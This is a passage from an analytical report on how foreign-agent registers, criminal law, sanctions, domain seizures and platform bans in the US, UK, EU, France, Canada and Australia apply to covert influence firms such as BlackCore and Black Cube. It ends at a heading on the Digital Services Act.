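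Critics of the retreat can point to the fall in new cases. Saul Ewing found no significant FARA prosecutions begun in 2025, and the Associated Press reported, in a story carried by PBS News, that charges of illegal foreign lobbying have plunged since Trump returned to office. Presidential pardons further weaken the threat of punishment. Before pardoning Cuellar, Trump had pardoned Manafort and the fundraiser Elliott Broidy, who had both pleaded guilty to FARA-related conspiracies.

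*DOJ Tightens FARA Enforcement*, advice to clients from the law firm Holtzman Vogel, disputes that the deterrent has gone. It cites Rivera's conviction and the 14-year sentence that the rapper Pras Michel received in November 2025 for offences including unregistered work for China. Prosecutors brought the foreign-agent charges in both cases under Joe Biden, so they show that the department was willing to finish some old prosecutions, but not that it was starting new ones. Michel's lawyer argued at sentencing that nobody would bring such a case today, which the prosecutor denied.

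Registrations are better evidence that the law still has some deterrent effect. Organisations registered at least at the same rate in 2025 as in 2024, and Clock Tower X was among them. A company with an American office and a client willing to appear in public has little to gain from breaking the law, even if the risk of prosecution is small. The figures do not cover organisations that chose to stay hidden.

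Even in 2024, a covert firm abroad had more reason to fear a FARA indictment than a conviction, which was unlikely. An indictment can name the firm's staff, make it risky for them to travel to countries that extradite to the United States, and expose its clients. The end of the task force may therefore matter more to such a firm than the limit on charges, because prosecutors can't indict operators if nobody looks for them.

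## Do other countries' registers do better?

Britain, Australia, Canada and France have all opened foreign-agent registers since 2018, and the EU is negotiating a directive that would require one in every member state. FARA covers agents of almost any foreign client, but the newer schemes apply only if the client has some link to a foreign state or political party, so they usually exclude agents of purely private clients.

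| Scheme | Foreign clients covered | Work done from abroad | Subcontractors | Maximum penalty | Record so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK (FIRS, 2025) | Governments, their agencies and governing parties, with stricter rules for Russia and Iran | Covers only activity in the UK, including through other people | No separate duty to register, but knowingly working under an unregistered arrangement can be an offence | Two years in prison, or five for Russia and Iran; unlimited fines | 11 public entries by 5 March 2026; no prosecution made public |
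| Australia (2018) | Governments, political organisations, and companies and individuals tied to them | Covers only activity in Australia | Must register if they act on the foreign client's behalf | Five years in prison | No prosecutions by the time of a parliamentary review in 2024 |
| Canada (August 2026) | States, companies they control, and parties seeking to govern | Probably covered if it concerns a Canadian political process | Probably must register if they knowingly work for someone acting for a foreign state | Five years in prison and a fine of C$5 million | Two public entries on 6 October 2026 |
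| France (October 2025) | Non-EU states, bodies they control or mostly fund, and non-EU parties | Untested | Must register if they act on the foreign client's order, request or direction | Three years in prison and a €45,000 fine for an individual | No reported prosecution |
| EU draft directive | Non-EU states, and bodies whose actions can be attributed to them | Covered, through a representative in the EU | Must register, in the Council's 2025 draft | Each member state decides | Not yet law |

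### Britain's two tiers

The Foreign Influence Registration Scheme (FIRS) came into force on 1 July 2025. Its political influence tier applies to work for any foreign power. According to the Home Office's *Foreign Influence Registration Scheme*, the enhanced tier applies only to foreign powers and organisations that ministers have named, and all of those named so far are from Russia and Iran.

A guide from a law firm, DLA Piper's *Westminster Watch* (2026), breaks the political influence tier into four conditions:

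1. Someone has an arrangement with a foreign power, which can be a contract or an informal exchange of favours.
2. The foreign power gives that person or organisation a direction.
3. The direction is to carry out political influence activities in the UK, personally or through someone else.
4. No exemption applies. Diplomats, lawyers and recognised news publishers have one.

Under FIRS, a direction is an order or instruction, formal or informal, that the recipient is obliged or compelled to follow. This is narrower than FARA, under which a request can be enough. If a foreign ministry asks a British influencer to post a video and the influencer is free to refuse, FIRS probably does not apply. It also does not apply to a charity that takes a foreign government's money if the charity's political work has no direct connection to the conditions of the grant. An influence-for-hire firm would be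 more likely to meet the test for direction, because its contract obliges it to do the work.

Political influence activities include contacting senior officials or politicians, communicating with the public, and providing money, goods or services to people in the UK. They must aim to influence an election or referendum, a government decision, a political party or the work of legislators. A campaign that only tries to improve the British public's opinion of a foreign country may therefore fall outside the scheme.

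Britain's register covers public communications only if they are not clearly labelled as directed by a foreign power. Clock Tower X had to register and label its websites under FARA, but a similar firm in Britain might be able to avoid registering its sites by labelling them clearly. Readers would know who was behind the sites but would have no public record of the contract. A covert firm can't use this exception because its avatars carry no label.

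A firm also has 28 days from making the arrangement to register it, so one hired four weeks before polling day could finish the job before its registration was due. The enhanced tier prevents this by requiring registration within ten days and before the work starts.

The enhanced tier also covers almost any activity in the UK, including commerce and research, so prosecutors do not have to prove a political aim. A Russian contractor acting on the Kremlin's orders would have to register if it paid someone in Britain to open accounts, even if nobody could show what the accounts were for. In March 2026, DLA Piper reported that the government was considering adding some Chinese state-linked bodies to the tier, though not China as a whole.

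### Eleven public entries

Eight months after FIRS began, its public register had 11 entries, according to a minister's written answer to Parliament (Jarvis, 2026, *Foreign Influence Registration Scheme*). The total number of registrations may be higher, because the government publishes enhanced-tier registrations only if they concern political influence, and it can withhold others for reasons such as safety or national security. The MP Jarvis was answering had also asked why the register showed no political influence work for enhanced-tier countries.

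Eleven is a small number, which could mean that people are ignoring the law, or that the test of direction excludes most foreign-funded work and clear labels exempt some of the rest. Enforcement figures would help to distinguish between these explanations. But in January 2026 Jarvis declined to give a "running commentary" on breaches, and in April answered a question about prosecutions by pointing to the scheme's first annual report.

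That report is supposed to give the number of registrations in both tiers, information notices, people charged and people convicted. The government promised it "as soon as practicable after 30 June 2026" but does not appear to have published it by early December. Australia is no faster. The Attorney-General's Department published its *2024-2025 Annual Report on the Operation of the Foreign Influence Transparency Scheme* (2026) on 10 February 2026, more than seven months after the end of the year it covers. A similar delay in Britain would push publication to February 2027.

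Information notices may turn out to be the most useful part of FIRS. The Home Office's *Guidance on information notices issued under the Foreign Influence Registration Scheme* explains that they let the government require people within the scheme's scope to hand over information. A British advertising agency would have to take such a notice seriously, but a firm in Tel Aviv with no British staff or assets could probably ignore it.

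### The five-country contract, with British voters

If the United Kingdom is country E in the five-country example, the ministry in A is a foreign power and its contract with the firm in B contains a direction. The posts are unlabelled and are meant to influence an election. Whether the firm has to register then depends on where the activity takes place. Skadden's *The UK Foreign Influence Registration Scheme* (2025), another law firm's guide, says the activity must be "carried out in the UK". The work of the firm's staff in B probably falls outside this wording, as it may fall outside FARA's "within the United States".

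But the firm must register if it hires a freelancer in Leeds to do the posting, because it is then carrying out activity in the UK through someone else. The freelancer does not have to register because they have no arrangement with the ministry, but they may commit an offence if they keep posting after learning what the work is. Under FARA, the freelancer would have to register too, because the firm counts as a foreign principal.

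That difference matters when investigators can find the firm but not the client. The Scottish case took place while FIRS was in force. Viginum suspects BlackCore, but no client is known. A private Israeli company is not a foreign power, so British prosecutors would need evidence that a government or governing party had given the orders.

FIRS does not cover private clients acting on their own account. In an example from DLA Piper, a lobbying firm that a foreign business hires to get British regulations relaxed does not have to register. Foreign opposition parties and British parties that hire foreign firms also fall outside the definition of a foreign power. If the ministry directs a private company to place the contract, the company has the arrangement with the foreign power and must register. The firm in B may know only the company, so investigators who found the firm would still need to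 link the company to the ministry.

### Canada, Australia and France

According to *Federal government launches foreign influence public registry* (Carolino, 2026), Canada's register opened on 4 August 2026 under an independent commissioner, Anton Boegman. People must register within 14 days of agreeing with a foreign principal to try to influence a Canadian political or governmental process. Those with existing arrangements had until 3 October.

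Three days after that deadline, the register listed two entries. The Canadian Press' *Foreign influence commissioner expects registration to increase as awareness grows* (2026) reports that Boegman's office had received about 30 more submissions over the weekend and was checking them. The government had expected about 1,767 registrants a year, so even if all 30 submissions were valid, the total would be about 2% of the forecast. Boegman told MPs that numbers would rise as people learned about the law, which is plausible for a register two months old. The forecast may also have been far too high.

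Canada's law is better worded than Britain's to cover a firm abroad, because it requires the political process to be Canadian but does not say that the work must take place in Canada. An employee in B who posts about a Canadian election on a foreign ministry's orders is therefore probably covered. The penalties include what Global News' *Canada’s foreign influence registry is now active. Here’s how it works* (2026) calls "hefty fines", but Canada would have to collect them from a firm with no Canadian assets.

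Australia's scheme has run the longest, since December 2018. Like Britain's, it covers only activity inside the country, but its definition of a foreign client is wider because it includes political organisations that are not in government. No one has been prosecuted under the scheme in more than five years, which suggests that a maximum sentence of five years in prison does little by itself to bring covert work into the open.

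France's register was already in force when the fake websites about La France Insoumise appeared in February 2026, but it did not help to identify the client. The law covers attempts to influence public decisions, such as the content of a law or the conduct of foreign policy, and it is debatable whether a smear against a candidate for mayor counts. Even if it does, prosecutors would have to show that the client was a foreign state, a body tied to one, or a foreign political party.

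### What Parliament and the Council want

The European Commission proposed the EU directive in December 2023. It would require anyone who carries out "interest representation", roughly lobbying and related campaigning, for a government outside the EU to join a national register. The proposal is based on the EU's power to regulate its internal market, so it focuses on paid services and similar activities. One stated reason for the proposal is that lobbying work now shifts towards the member states with the weakest rules.

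The European Parliament adopted its position on transparency rules for interest representation on 27 November 2025, by 392 votes to 88 with 133 abstentions. According to Parliament's summary, *Establishing harmonised requirements in the internal market on transparency of interest representation* (2025), its definition of interest representation includes organising communication or advertising campaigns on digital platforms and social media. Firms would have to register before starting this work. Parliament also wants independent supervisors, a warning before any penalty, and a single public portal for searching all the national registers. For serious or repeated breaches, governments could suspend or withdraw a firm's registration, which would worry a lobbying company in Brussels but would not punish a covert firm that had never registered.

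The Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, seems to want a narrower law. *Proposal for a Directive on Transparency of Interest Representation*, its compromise text from June 2025, describes interest representation as communication with public officials meant to influence policy or decisions. It mentions social media messages "directly targeted to public officials". A network of avatars talking to voters would not obviously fit that description. Comments under a minister's posts come closer, but they are usually aimed at other readers.

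The Council of the EU's *Transparency of interest representation* (2026) announced that the Council agreed its final negotiating position on 2 December 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU sets path for lobbying transparency, targets non-EU influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the position keeps the Commission's scope by covering work for non-EU countries, but clarifies what counts as interest representation. It also makes the member state whose public officials are targeted responsible for enforcement. That rule makes little sense for a campaign aimed only at voters, which suggests that the narrower definition has survived.

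The Council would also link the national registers through an existing EU information system. A firm would register in the country where it is established, and that country would notify the other countries where the firm planned to work. Governments could add stricter rules under certain conditions and choose their own penalties, with no upper limit.

Talks between Parliament and the Council are only now beginning. Ireland, which chairs the Council until the end of December, wants to move quickly, but Lithuania takes over in January 2027 and will probably run most of the negotiations. Member states would then have to write any agreed directive into national law before it could bind anyone.

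### The same contract under the EU draft

Suppose country E is an EU member and A and B are outside the EU. The firm in B could not argue that working from abroad exempts it, because the Council's 2025 text requires firms outside the EU to appoint a legal representative inside it. FARA and FIRS are less clear on this point. If the firm did appoint a representative, E's authorities would also have someone to question.

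The text's rules for the supply chain also differ from those of FIRS. Subcontractors who carry out interest representation would have to register themselves, and the firms above them would have to tell them that the work is for a foreign state. A freelancer in D could no longer claim that nobody had told them a government was involved. But someone paid a few dollars a post is unlikely to appoint a representative in Europe. The text excludes online platforms and ancillary services such as printing, and renting out a language model would probably count as ancillary.

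Whether the avatars' posts are covered depends on which definition is adopted. Parliament's version includes social media campaigns, but only if they aim to influence policy, law or public decision-making. Trying to sway an election arguably meets that test, and the Council's 2025 text calls voters "important decision-makers in their own right". But if the law covers only communication with officials, the firm could spend the entire budget on influencing voters without having to register.

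The directive covers a private client only if its actions can be attributed to a foreign state. Authorities would decide this case by case, looking at who controls the company, whether a government gave it instructions, and how large a role the state plays in that country's economy. The directive would cover a mining company that attacks a candidate on its government's instructions, but not one that does so to protect its own licence, though the posts in E could be identical. It also would not cover a campaign that one EU government buys against voters in another EU country, because it applies only to clients outside the EU and the wider European Economic Area.

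### Why would a covert firm register?

A covert firm won't register the work it is paid to hide, but it could register any open contracts, describe them vaguely and show the entry to potential customers as proof that it is respectable. FIRS "does not regulate the activity of foreign actors", as Jarvis told Parliament, so a registered firm can carry on as before unless another law stops it. Under the Council's 2025 text, the officials who run a register would check that an entry is complete and free of obvious errors, but not examine in depth whether it is true.

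Registers are more likely to affect the people a covert firm needs in the target state. Businesses such as the press-release service in the French case have an address, a bank account and a reputation to protect. The Council's text would entitle any firm that provides interest representation to ask its customer to declare whether it is acting for a foreign state. A covert client could lie, but investigators could later use the signed declaration. The declaration might also make the supplier hesitate. This would raise the cost of distribution, which AI has done little to reduce, but only if the law covers the supplier's own work. It may not cover many publishing and advertising services.

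### When a register becomes a weapon

Opponents argue that these laws will burden honest organisations while covert firms, such as those running networks of avatars, ignore them. The law firm Stone King warns that the breadth of FIRS and its reliance on self-assessment may unduly burden charities and other non-governmental organisations. A charity with a foreign grant must read the guidance and perhaps pay for legal advice.

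A more serious danger is that governments use a register to discredit their critics. Russia's law of 2012 required organisations that received foreign money and engaged in loosely defined "political activity" to register as foreign agents, a phrase that in Russian suggests spying. The authorities later extended the law to journalists and other individuals. In December 2021 Russia's Supreme Court ordered the closure of Memorial, which had documented Soviet repression, partly because it had failed to put the "foreign agent" label on its publications. Since 2022 the government has been able to apply the law to anyone "under foreign influence" without showing that they received foreign money.

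Hungary's 2017 law applied to organisations that received more than 7.2 million forints (then a little over €20,000) a year from abroad. They had to register and describe themselves on their websites and publications as supported from abroad, whatever they did with the money. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2020 that the law was discriminatory and unjustified, and Hungary repealed it in 2021. In 2023 Hungary created a Sovereignty Protection Office with broad powers to investigate organisations it suspected of serving foreign interests.

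A 2024 Georgian law required organisations that received more than 20% of their income from abroad to register as "pursuing the interests of a foreign power". That description would cover most of the country's independent media and election monitors, since few Georgian donors can support them. In 2025 Georgia added a law that its government presented as a copy of FARA. American courts and prosecutors have narrowed how FARA works in practice, but those limits do not apply in Georgia.

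These cases show that the objection is hard to answer through careful drafting alone. The label harms an organisation even if nobody is prosecuted, because donors and sources may stay away. It also helps the government that imposes it, which can respond to a report on corruption by pointing to who paid for the research. Every democracy that adopts a register makes it easier for other governments to defend theirs. BCSDN, a Balkan network of civil society organisations, reports fears that authorities in the Balkans and Turkey could present the EU directive as support for their own "foreign agent" campaigns. It also warns that vague terms such as "third-country sponsor" leave room for misuse when member states write the directive into national law.

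### The safeguards on offer

The EU draft responds mainly by regulating work done for a foreign state instead of foreign funding. Under the Council's 2025 text, a general grant would not require an organisation to register if the organisation would have got the money anyway or was pursuing its own established aims. Hungary's 2017 law made no such distinction. Registers would have to present their contents factually and neutrally, and organisations could challenge decisions in court. They could also ask the authorities to withhold details that might expose someone to violence or intimidation, and those details would stay private until the authorities had decided.

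Parliament's demand for independent supervisors may matter more than the wording, because the supervisors would decide whether a grant came with instructions. A hostile minister could find instructions in an ordinary funding agreement, since these usually say what the money is for. Parliament would also require a warning before any penalty, which would at least give a small charity time to correct a mistake.

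The Council's decision to allow stricter national rules works against the safeguards. Under its position, these rules must not amount to arbitrary restrictions on particular organisations, and the Court of Justice could strike them down if they did. But Hungary's law had been in force for three years when the Court ruled against it. Governments outside the EU would not be bound by the safeguards, so they could copy the register without them.

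## Can criminal law and sanctions reach a firm abroad?

A covert firm that ignores every register may still be breaking other laws in the target state. Britain and France both have offences that cover paid deception for a foreign client, and both claim jurisdiction over people who have never entered the country. Neither country appears to have tried anyone from a foreign influence firm for these offences.

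### Britain's foreign interference offence

The UK's National Security Act 2023 created an offence of foreign interference with a maximum sentence of 14 years. Prosecutors have to prove three things:

- **Conduct.** The defendant committed another crime, coerced someone or made a misrepresentation. Lying about one's identity counts, and so can presenting true information in a misleading way.
- **Effect.** The defendant intended a listed effect, such as interfering with how people take part in British politics, or was reckless about causing it.
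- **Foreign power.** The defendant acted for a foreign power and knew or should have known it, or intended to benefit one.

The offence applies to conduct anywhere in the world, by people of any nationality. If the United Kingdom is country E in the five-country example, an employee in B who comments on a Scottish election as an invented voter from Dundee could be guilty of it. FIRS, by contrast, covers only activity in the UK.

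The third element is the hardest to prove. As under FIRS, a private client doesn't count as a foreign power. Prosecutors who rely on an intention to benefit a foreign power don't have to identify which one, which helps when the client is hidden. But a contractor can argue that it only intended to get paid.

British election law has an older offence that applies even without a foreign client. It covers false statements of fact about a candidate's personal character or conduct, made to affect the election result. The penalty is only a fine, and the offence does not cover lies about a candidate's policies.

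### What French prosecutors can charge

France has no separate crime of foreign interference. In January 2026 the Ministère de la Justice told prosecutors in its *Circulaire relative à la mobilisation de l’autorité judiciaire* (2026) which existing offences to use instead, including some that had fallen out of use. Four of the offences it listed could apply to a firm like BlackCore.

| Offence | What prosecutors must show | Maximum prison term | Difficulty |
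|---|---|---|---|
| Dealings with a foreign power, company or organisation | Contact likely to harm the nation's fundamental interests | Ten years | A smear against a mayoral candidate may not be grave enough |
| False election news | Deceit that changed votes or made people abstain | One year | Few people saw the material |
| Tampering with a data system | Bots that manipulated a platform's systems | Usually three to five years | Courts may not treat fake accounts as tampering |
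| Identity theft | Use of a real person's identity to disturb or discredit them | One year | Most avatars are invented people |

The first offence fits the trade surprisingly well. It does not require the dealings to succeed, and the ministry cites a 1918 judgment against a man who took an enemy country's money to start a campaign in the French press. French law also applies to attacks on the nation's fundamental interests committed abroad, and it treats an online offence against someone living in France as committed there.

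Since 2024, courts have also been able to impose heavier sentences for many offences when the offender meant to serve a foreign power or company. The ministry's list of these offences includes offences against people, fraud, property damage and hacking, but not false election news or defamation.

According to *Paris prosecutors probe alleged foreign smear campaigns in local elections* (Stargardter, 2026), the prosecutors said in May that foreign interference means only the acts of a foreign state, so a foreign company or individual who commissioned the smears would not be guilty of it. That client could still be guilty of the ten-year offence, which expressly covers dealings with foreign companies.

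Defamation law requires no foreign connection, but in France the time limit for bringing a case is normally three months. The fake sites appeared in February, and the press did not name BlackCore until May. A candidate who waits to find out who was responsible can easily miss the deadline, and should instead file against persons unknown.

A faster remedy exists for some elections. A Paris court can order measures to stop the mass, artificial spread of plainly false information, and must rule within 48 hours. The ministry lists presidential, parliamentary and European elections as eligible, but not municipal ones. The order should therefore be available for the 2027 presidential election, but it was not available to the municipal candidates in Marseille and Toulouse.

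### From a charge to a defendant

Investigators can get some evidence without the home state's help. Since August 2026, prosecutors in most EU countries have been able to send orders for records directly to platforms and hosting companies that serve EU customers, even if the company is based elsewhere. Orders for the contents of messages normally require a suspected offence with a maximum sentence of at least three years in prison. The ten-year French offence meets this threshold, but the offence of false election news does not. American law may still stop an American company from releasing message contents without an American court order. Britain's agreement with the United States, in force since 2022, removes this obstacle for serious crimes.

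These records can identify the firm's staff, as Ionov's iCloud account did for the FBI in the Uhuru case. The contract and the client's payments are more likely to be in the firm's own files and bank accounts, and E has to ask B for those.

France, Britain and Israel all belong to the European conventions on legal assistance and extradition. The assistance convention lets a state refuse a request that concerns a political offence or would harm its security or other essential interests. In its circular, the French ministry reminds prosecutors that France, too, can refuse foreign requests on similar grounds.

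Extradition also requires that the conduct be a crime in both countries. An espionage charge gives France its best claim to jurisdiction, but it is probably the worst charge to put in an extradition request, because espionage is the traditional example of a political offence, for which states don't extradite.

Hacking would be a better charge, because France and Israel have both joined the Budapest Convention, which obliges members to outlaw it. But the French ministry's theory that running bots can count as tampering with a data system is ambitious, and an Israeli court need not accept it. Israel does extradite its citizens, but if they also live in Israel, the requesting country must promise to let them return to serve any sentence there.

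| What E needs | If B tolerates the trade | If B is also the client |
|---|---|---|
| Records from platforms and AI companies | Often available, if the companies are outside B | Often available, but unlikely to show who ordered the work |
| The firm's contracts and bank records | B's police may give the request low priority | B would be handing over evidence against itself |
| A matching crime in B | There may be none | B can also defend the work as official business |
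| The suspects | B's courts may refuse for lack of a matching crime | B can call the offence political |

A tolerant home state can refuse at three of these four steps without breaking a treaty. It can also leave E without an answer, because E has no court that could make it respond sooner.

### France waits for Israel

The French inquiry into BlackCore has gone furthest. After the press named BlackCore, a lawyer for one of the deputies the firm had targeted filed a criminal complaint on 18 May, according to the Assemblée nationale. On 27 May, Paris prosecutors opened an investigation on their own initiative. They added material from inquiries already under way in Marseille and Toulouse, and assigned the case to the section that handles military affairs and attacks on the nation's fundamental interests.

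French election judges can also annul a result if deception probably changed it, without identifying who was behind it. In a parliamentary exchange that month, recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Ingérences étrangères lors des élections municipales*, Interior Minister Laurent Nuñez said an election court would decide whether the operation had distorted the vote. He called the interference clearly malicious but not very visible, and its low visibility makes annulment unlikely unless the margin was tiny.

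In June, Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu said France had asked Israel to explain BlackCore's actions and help find whoever had ordered them. Israel's embassy replied that Israel had no intention of interfering in French politics, and that it was waiting for details from the French investigation so that it could conduct its own (Stargardter, 2026). Each government was therefore waiting for information from the other.

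Israel's answer is reasonable enough, since police need something to start from, and France could send the technical evidence that Viginum had already published. But no further reply appears to have become public by early December, and French prosecutors have not announced any charges.

Two facts make the case harder. French courts can convict companies, but BlackCore is only a trading name, so prosecutors need to name individuals or one of the registered firms linked to it. Blast's *Comment Elnet a tenté d’étouffer des candidats LFI pendant les municipales*, a French investigative article, also quotes Viginum describing Yigal Unna, a former head of Israel's national cyber agency, as a central figure in the wider group of companies that includes BlackCore. The request therefore asks Israel to investigate a group that includes one of its former senior officials, although this does not show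 that Unna or the Israeli state took part in the French operation.

### Britain and the United States

British authorities did much less. First Minister John Swinney called for "urgent steps" against foreign online interference. Several weeks later, for *How disinformation attacks targeted the Scottish election*, Paterson (2026) asked what the Scottish Government had since discussed with London or Paris. A spokesperson did not say, and pointed to Swinney's call for the UK Government, which is responsible for national security, to act.

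The UK Government has said little in public. Carroll (2026) reports in *UK Government Won’t Release Files on Israeli Firm ‘Meddling’ in Election* that the Cabinet Office refused a newspaper's request for its files on BlackCore, citing national security and the need to "avoid giving offence to other nations". The Scottish Government released some of its own files, which suggest that Swinney and other ministers first learned of the allegations from the media. The Cabinet Office's refusal shows that diplomatic relations affected what the public could learn, but it doesn't prove that the UK Government is doing nothing, because governments often keep live investigations secret.

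Parliament has passed the National Security (State Threats) Act, which lets the Home Secretary designate foreign state bodies and groups linked to them. A memorandum lodged with the Scottish Parliament (2026) lists offences of supporting or assisting a designated body and of obtaining material benefits from one. These offences could deter a freelancer in Leeds from working for a customer they knew was designated. Paterson doubts that the Act covers BlackCore, because French investigators did not link its Scottish work to any government or client.

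The FBI declined to comment in June, and the federal cyber defence agency CISA and the New York police did not immediately answer Reuters. No American investigation of BlackCore has since become public. Investigators may have sensibly chosen to spend their time elsewhere, given how little Viginum found in New York. The closure of the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force the year before may also be a reason.

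### The people courts can reach

Criminal law works better against people in the target state. La Lettre's *Ingérences étrangères* (2026) reported in October that a second investigating judge had joined the French inquiry that grew out of the BFM TV affair, in which Team Jorge claimed to have placed an item on television. A lobbyist, a member of parliament and a journalist are under formal investigation, which comes before any decision on a trial.

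In Britain, Nathan Gill, a former leader of the Reform UK party in Wales, was sentenced to ten and a half years in prison in November 2025 for taking bribes to promote pro-Russian positions. Paterson puts the payments at up to £40,000. Prosecutors used the Bribery Act and did not need the new interference offence. The former Ukrainian politician who paid Gill was not on trial.

Extradition can also work between states that trust each other's courts. In 2024, vandals painted red hands on the Holocaust memorial in Paris. Police in Bulgaria and Croatia arrested three of the suspects, who were later tried in Paris, and a fourth was convicted in his absence. Laure Beccuau, the chief prosecutor of Paris, said the trial had exposed in court, for the first time, an attempt to stir up division and fear (Beccuau (2026), in *Audience solennelle de rentrée + installation du PNACO*). Inside the EU, a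 European arrest warrant normally obliges one member state to hand over a suspect wanted by another. French prosecutors could therefore reach an influence firm in Sofia far more easily than one in Tel Aviv.

### Black Cube in Slovenia

In the Slovenian affair, the foreigners came to the target state in person. Representatives of Black Cube, an Israeli private intelligence firm, visited the Ljubljana headquarters of Janez Janša's party, the SDS, in late December 2025, according to coverage linked from Mladina's *Kaj so v Ljubljani počeli Mosadovi agenti?* (2026). Covertly recorded videos began to circulate about three months later, around the time of the March parliamentary election. Janša admitted on television that he had met one person from the firm once. Mladina, a weekly, is highly critical of him, and a meeting does not establish that his party hired Black Cube or had anything to do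 with the videos.

Jurisdiction should be easier to establish in the Black Cube case than in the BlackCore case. At least one relevant meeting took place in Ljubljana, and Slovenian police can question the politician who attended it without asking another country. Mladina's *Policija še vedno ni zaslišala Janeza Janše* (2026) reported that they had not done so three months into the investigation. Mladina's *Kaj je s primerom Black Cube?* (2026) reported that when asked about their progress in August, the police said they had set up a working group. Israel's ambassador dismissed the alleged interference as a conspiracy theory rooted in Slovenian antisemitism.

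Janša, a subject of the allegations, is now prime minister of the state that would have to investigate them. On 30 June the governing coalition voted down an opposition proposal for a parliamentary inquiry, according to Haberler's *Slovenya'da iktidar milletvekilleri, İsrailli istihbarat şirketinin seçime etkisinin araştırılmasını istemedi* (2026). The opposition got an inquiry in October, probably because Slovenia's constitution obliges parliament to open one when a third of its members demand it.

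The coalition had by then obtained its own inquiry. On 22 October, a day before the opposition's was approved, parliament ordered an investigation into whether the intelligence service and police had abused their powers in the affair, according to *Black Cube*, a report on the news site Siol. Another Siol report, *Žan Mahnič*, had described a parliamentary committee's plan to check how police handled data they gave to prosecutors. In the first week of December, Janša convened the national security council, with the president and all parliamentary parties, to discuss foreign interference in the election.

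Both inquiries could be justified, because a leak or a politically directed police operation would be serious too. But parliament, where the prime minister's coalition has a majority, is now investigating the investigators, so an officer might well hesitate to push the original case.

### How an asset freeze works

Sanctions avoid many of the problems of a trial. A government puts a person or company on a public list, usually after finding reasonable grounds to suspect or believe that they did something the sanctions rules cover. Banks within its jurisdiction must then block the listed party's money, and nobody there may provide it with funds. The freeze generally extends to companies that the listed party mostly owns. Listed individuals may also face a travel ban. The listed party can challenge the decision in court, but only after the freeze has taken effect.

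The practical reach of sanctions depends on where the firm's money goes. In the five-country example, an asset freeze by E hurts the firm in B only if the firm banks in E or buys something there. American sanctions reach further because many international payments are in dollars and pass through American banks. They also forbid Americans to provide services to a listed company, so if the AI company in C were American, it would have to close the firm's account.

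British sanctions have a particular weakness in this trade because a foreign campaign on social media need not spend any money in the UK, as a government-commissioned review by Philip Rycroft, a former senior civil servant, pointed out. Paterson quotes his conclusion that it is "next to impossible" for Britain to stop the finance.

Since 2024, France has had its own power to freeze assets over foreign interference. The law covers the spread of false information, but only by someone acting at the request or on behalf of a foreign power. France could not use it against BlackCore on the evidence published so far, because nobody has identified the client.

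### Did the listed contractors stop?

The best-known sanctions in this field target Russian contractors. In July 2023 the EU sanctioned the Social Design Agency (SDA), its partner company Structura, and ANO Dialog, a state-linked organisation in Moscow. The United States sanctioned SDA and Structura in March 2024 and ANO Dialog that September. Britain sanctioned SDA and Structura in October 2024, and 14 more people from SDA in May 2025.

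SDA carried on after the EU listed it in July 2023. Between then and October 2024, researchers from Check First, Reset Tech and AI Forensics counted more than 8,000 political advertisements on Facebook that they linked to SDA. Meta has more recently removed a network tied to SDA. Britain listed 14 more people from SDA, which suggests that officials did not think the first round of sanctions had worked.

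The listings may still have made the work slower or more expensive, though none of this evidence can measure that. But SDA was a poor target for financial pressure because it worked for the Kremlin from Moscow and could collect its fees in roubles through Russian banks.

An Israeli or British firm that depends on foreign contracts and needs a working bank account has much more to lose from sanctions. Yet none of the three governments appears to have listed BlackCore or any of the five firms that dominated the trade before generative AI. Good relations with a firm's home state are an obstacle to sanctions but don't rule them out. In March 2024 the United States sanctioned Intellexa, a spyware group founded by a former Israeli officer. Sanctions rules can also be too narrow. The American order on election interference covers only federal elections, so it would not apply to a race for mayor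 of New York.

A government cannot put a firm on a sanctions list until someone has identified it. Ben-Am and Michlin-Shapir (2026), in *The Influence-Cybercrime Nexus*, a paper for an Israeli security think tank, cite an EU finding that 65% of the foreign manipulation it detected could not be attributed to anyone. They argue that sanctions assume opponents who are identifiable and care about their reputation, and that this does not describe the criminal suppliers of servers, SIM cards and stolen logins.

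### Seizing Doppelganger's domains

A government can also seize the equipment a foreign firm uses, instead of its money. On 4 September 2024 the United States seized 32 web domains used by Doppelganger, the Russian campaign that cloned Western newspapers. It needed only a court warrant, not Russia's cooperation, because American companies administered the domain names and could redirect visitors to a government notice.

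Prosecutors relied on trademark law, since the sites copied real newspapers' names and logos, and on money-laundering law. They did not have to show that the articles were false, or that anyone had failed to register under FARA. The sanctions had not stopped SDA, but they gave prosecutors part of the legal basis for taking its websites, because a sanctioned company may not buy services from an American domain registrar.

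The operators lost those addresses two months before the presidential election, and every link and advertisement that pointed to them stopped working. A new domain name often costs about $10 a year, so the operators could replace all 32 for only a few hundred dollars, though they would also have to copy the sites and spread new links. Ben-Am and Michlin-Shapir describe the seizure as a short-term response to an election. They think removing one supplier does little when a client can buy the same service from another.

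They recommend sustained action against the suppliers that many operations share, and cite the Dutch authorities' seizure of 800 servers in May 2026. The seizure reportedly disrupted Iranian cyber espionage, so it is only indirect evidence about influence campaigns. But servers cost more to replace than domain names, and one hosting company may serve dozens of customers whom no investigator has identified.

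The FBI affidavit released with the seizure remained useful after the disruption ended because it documented the link between contractor and client. French investigators still lack evidence of such a link for BlackCore.

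## What can platforms, advertising rules and AI companies stop?

American prosecutors needed a court warrant to seize Doppelganger's domains. Meta's terms of service let it close a thousand accounts run by an influence firm without asking a judge or the firm's home state, and an AI company can cut off the firm just as easily. Both companies can act before they know who the firm's client is.

### How a platform bans a firm

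A ban usually starts with the accounts. Meta's investigators group accounts that share technical traces or habits and remove the whole network at once, because operators who lose a few accounts at a time can work out how they were detected. If the evidence links the network to a company, Meta may also ban the company, as it did with Archimedes and STOIC. Any account its staff later open for the business breaks the rules, even if it never posts anything false.

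The cease-and-desist letters that Meta sent to both firms withdrew their permission to use its services. Such a letter cannot force a firm to stop, though it would help Meta in a lawsuit. Meta does not appear to have sued either firm, but in 2019 its subsidiary WhatsApp sued the Israeli spyware maker NSO Group in California over hacking. In 2025 the judge barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp and cut the jury's award from more than $167 million to about $4 million. The case took six years, and hacking is easier to prove unlawful than running avatars.

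A ban also covers only the company's own services, so Meta could do nothing about STOIC's accounts on X. And it depends on a definition that the company can change. Kunst and colleagues cite 2025 research finding that Meta had gradually narrowed its definition of coordinated inauthentic behaviour, from people and organisations in general to "adversarial threat actors". A political party that sends AI-written posts to real supporters would probably fall outside the narrower definition, since the supporters use their own names and nobody would call the party an adversary.

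### What the Digital Services Act requires

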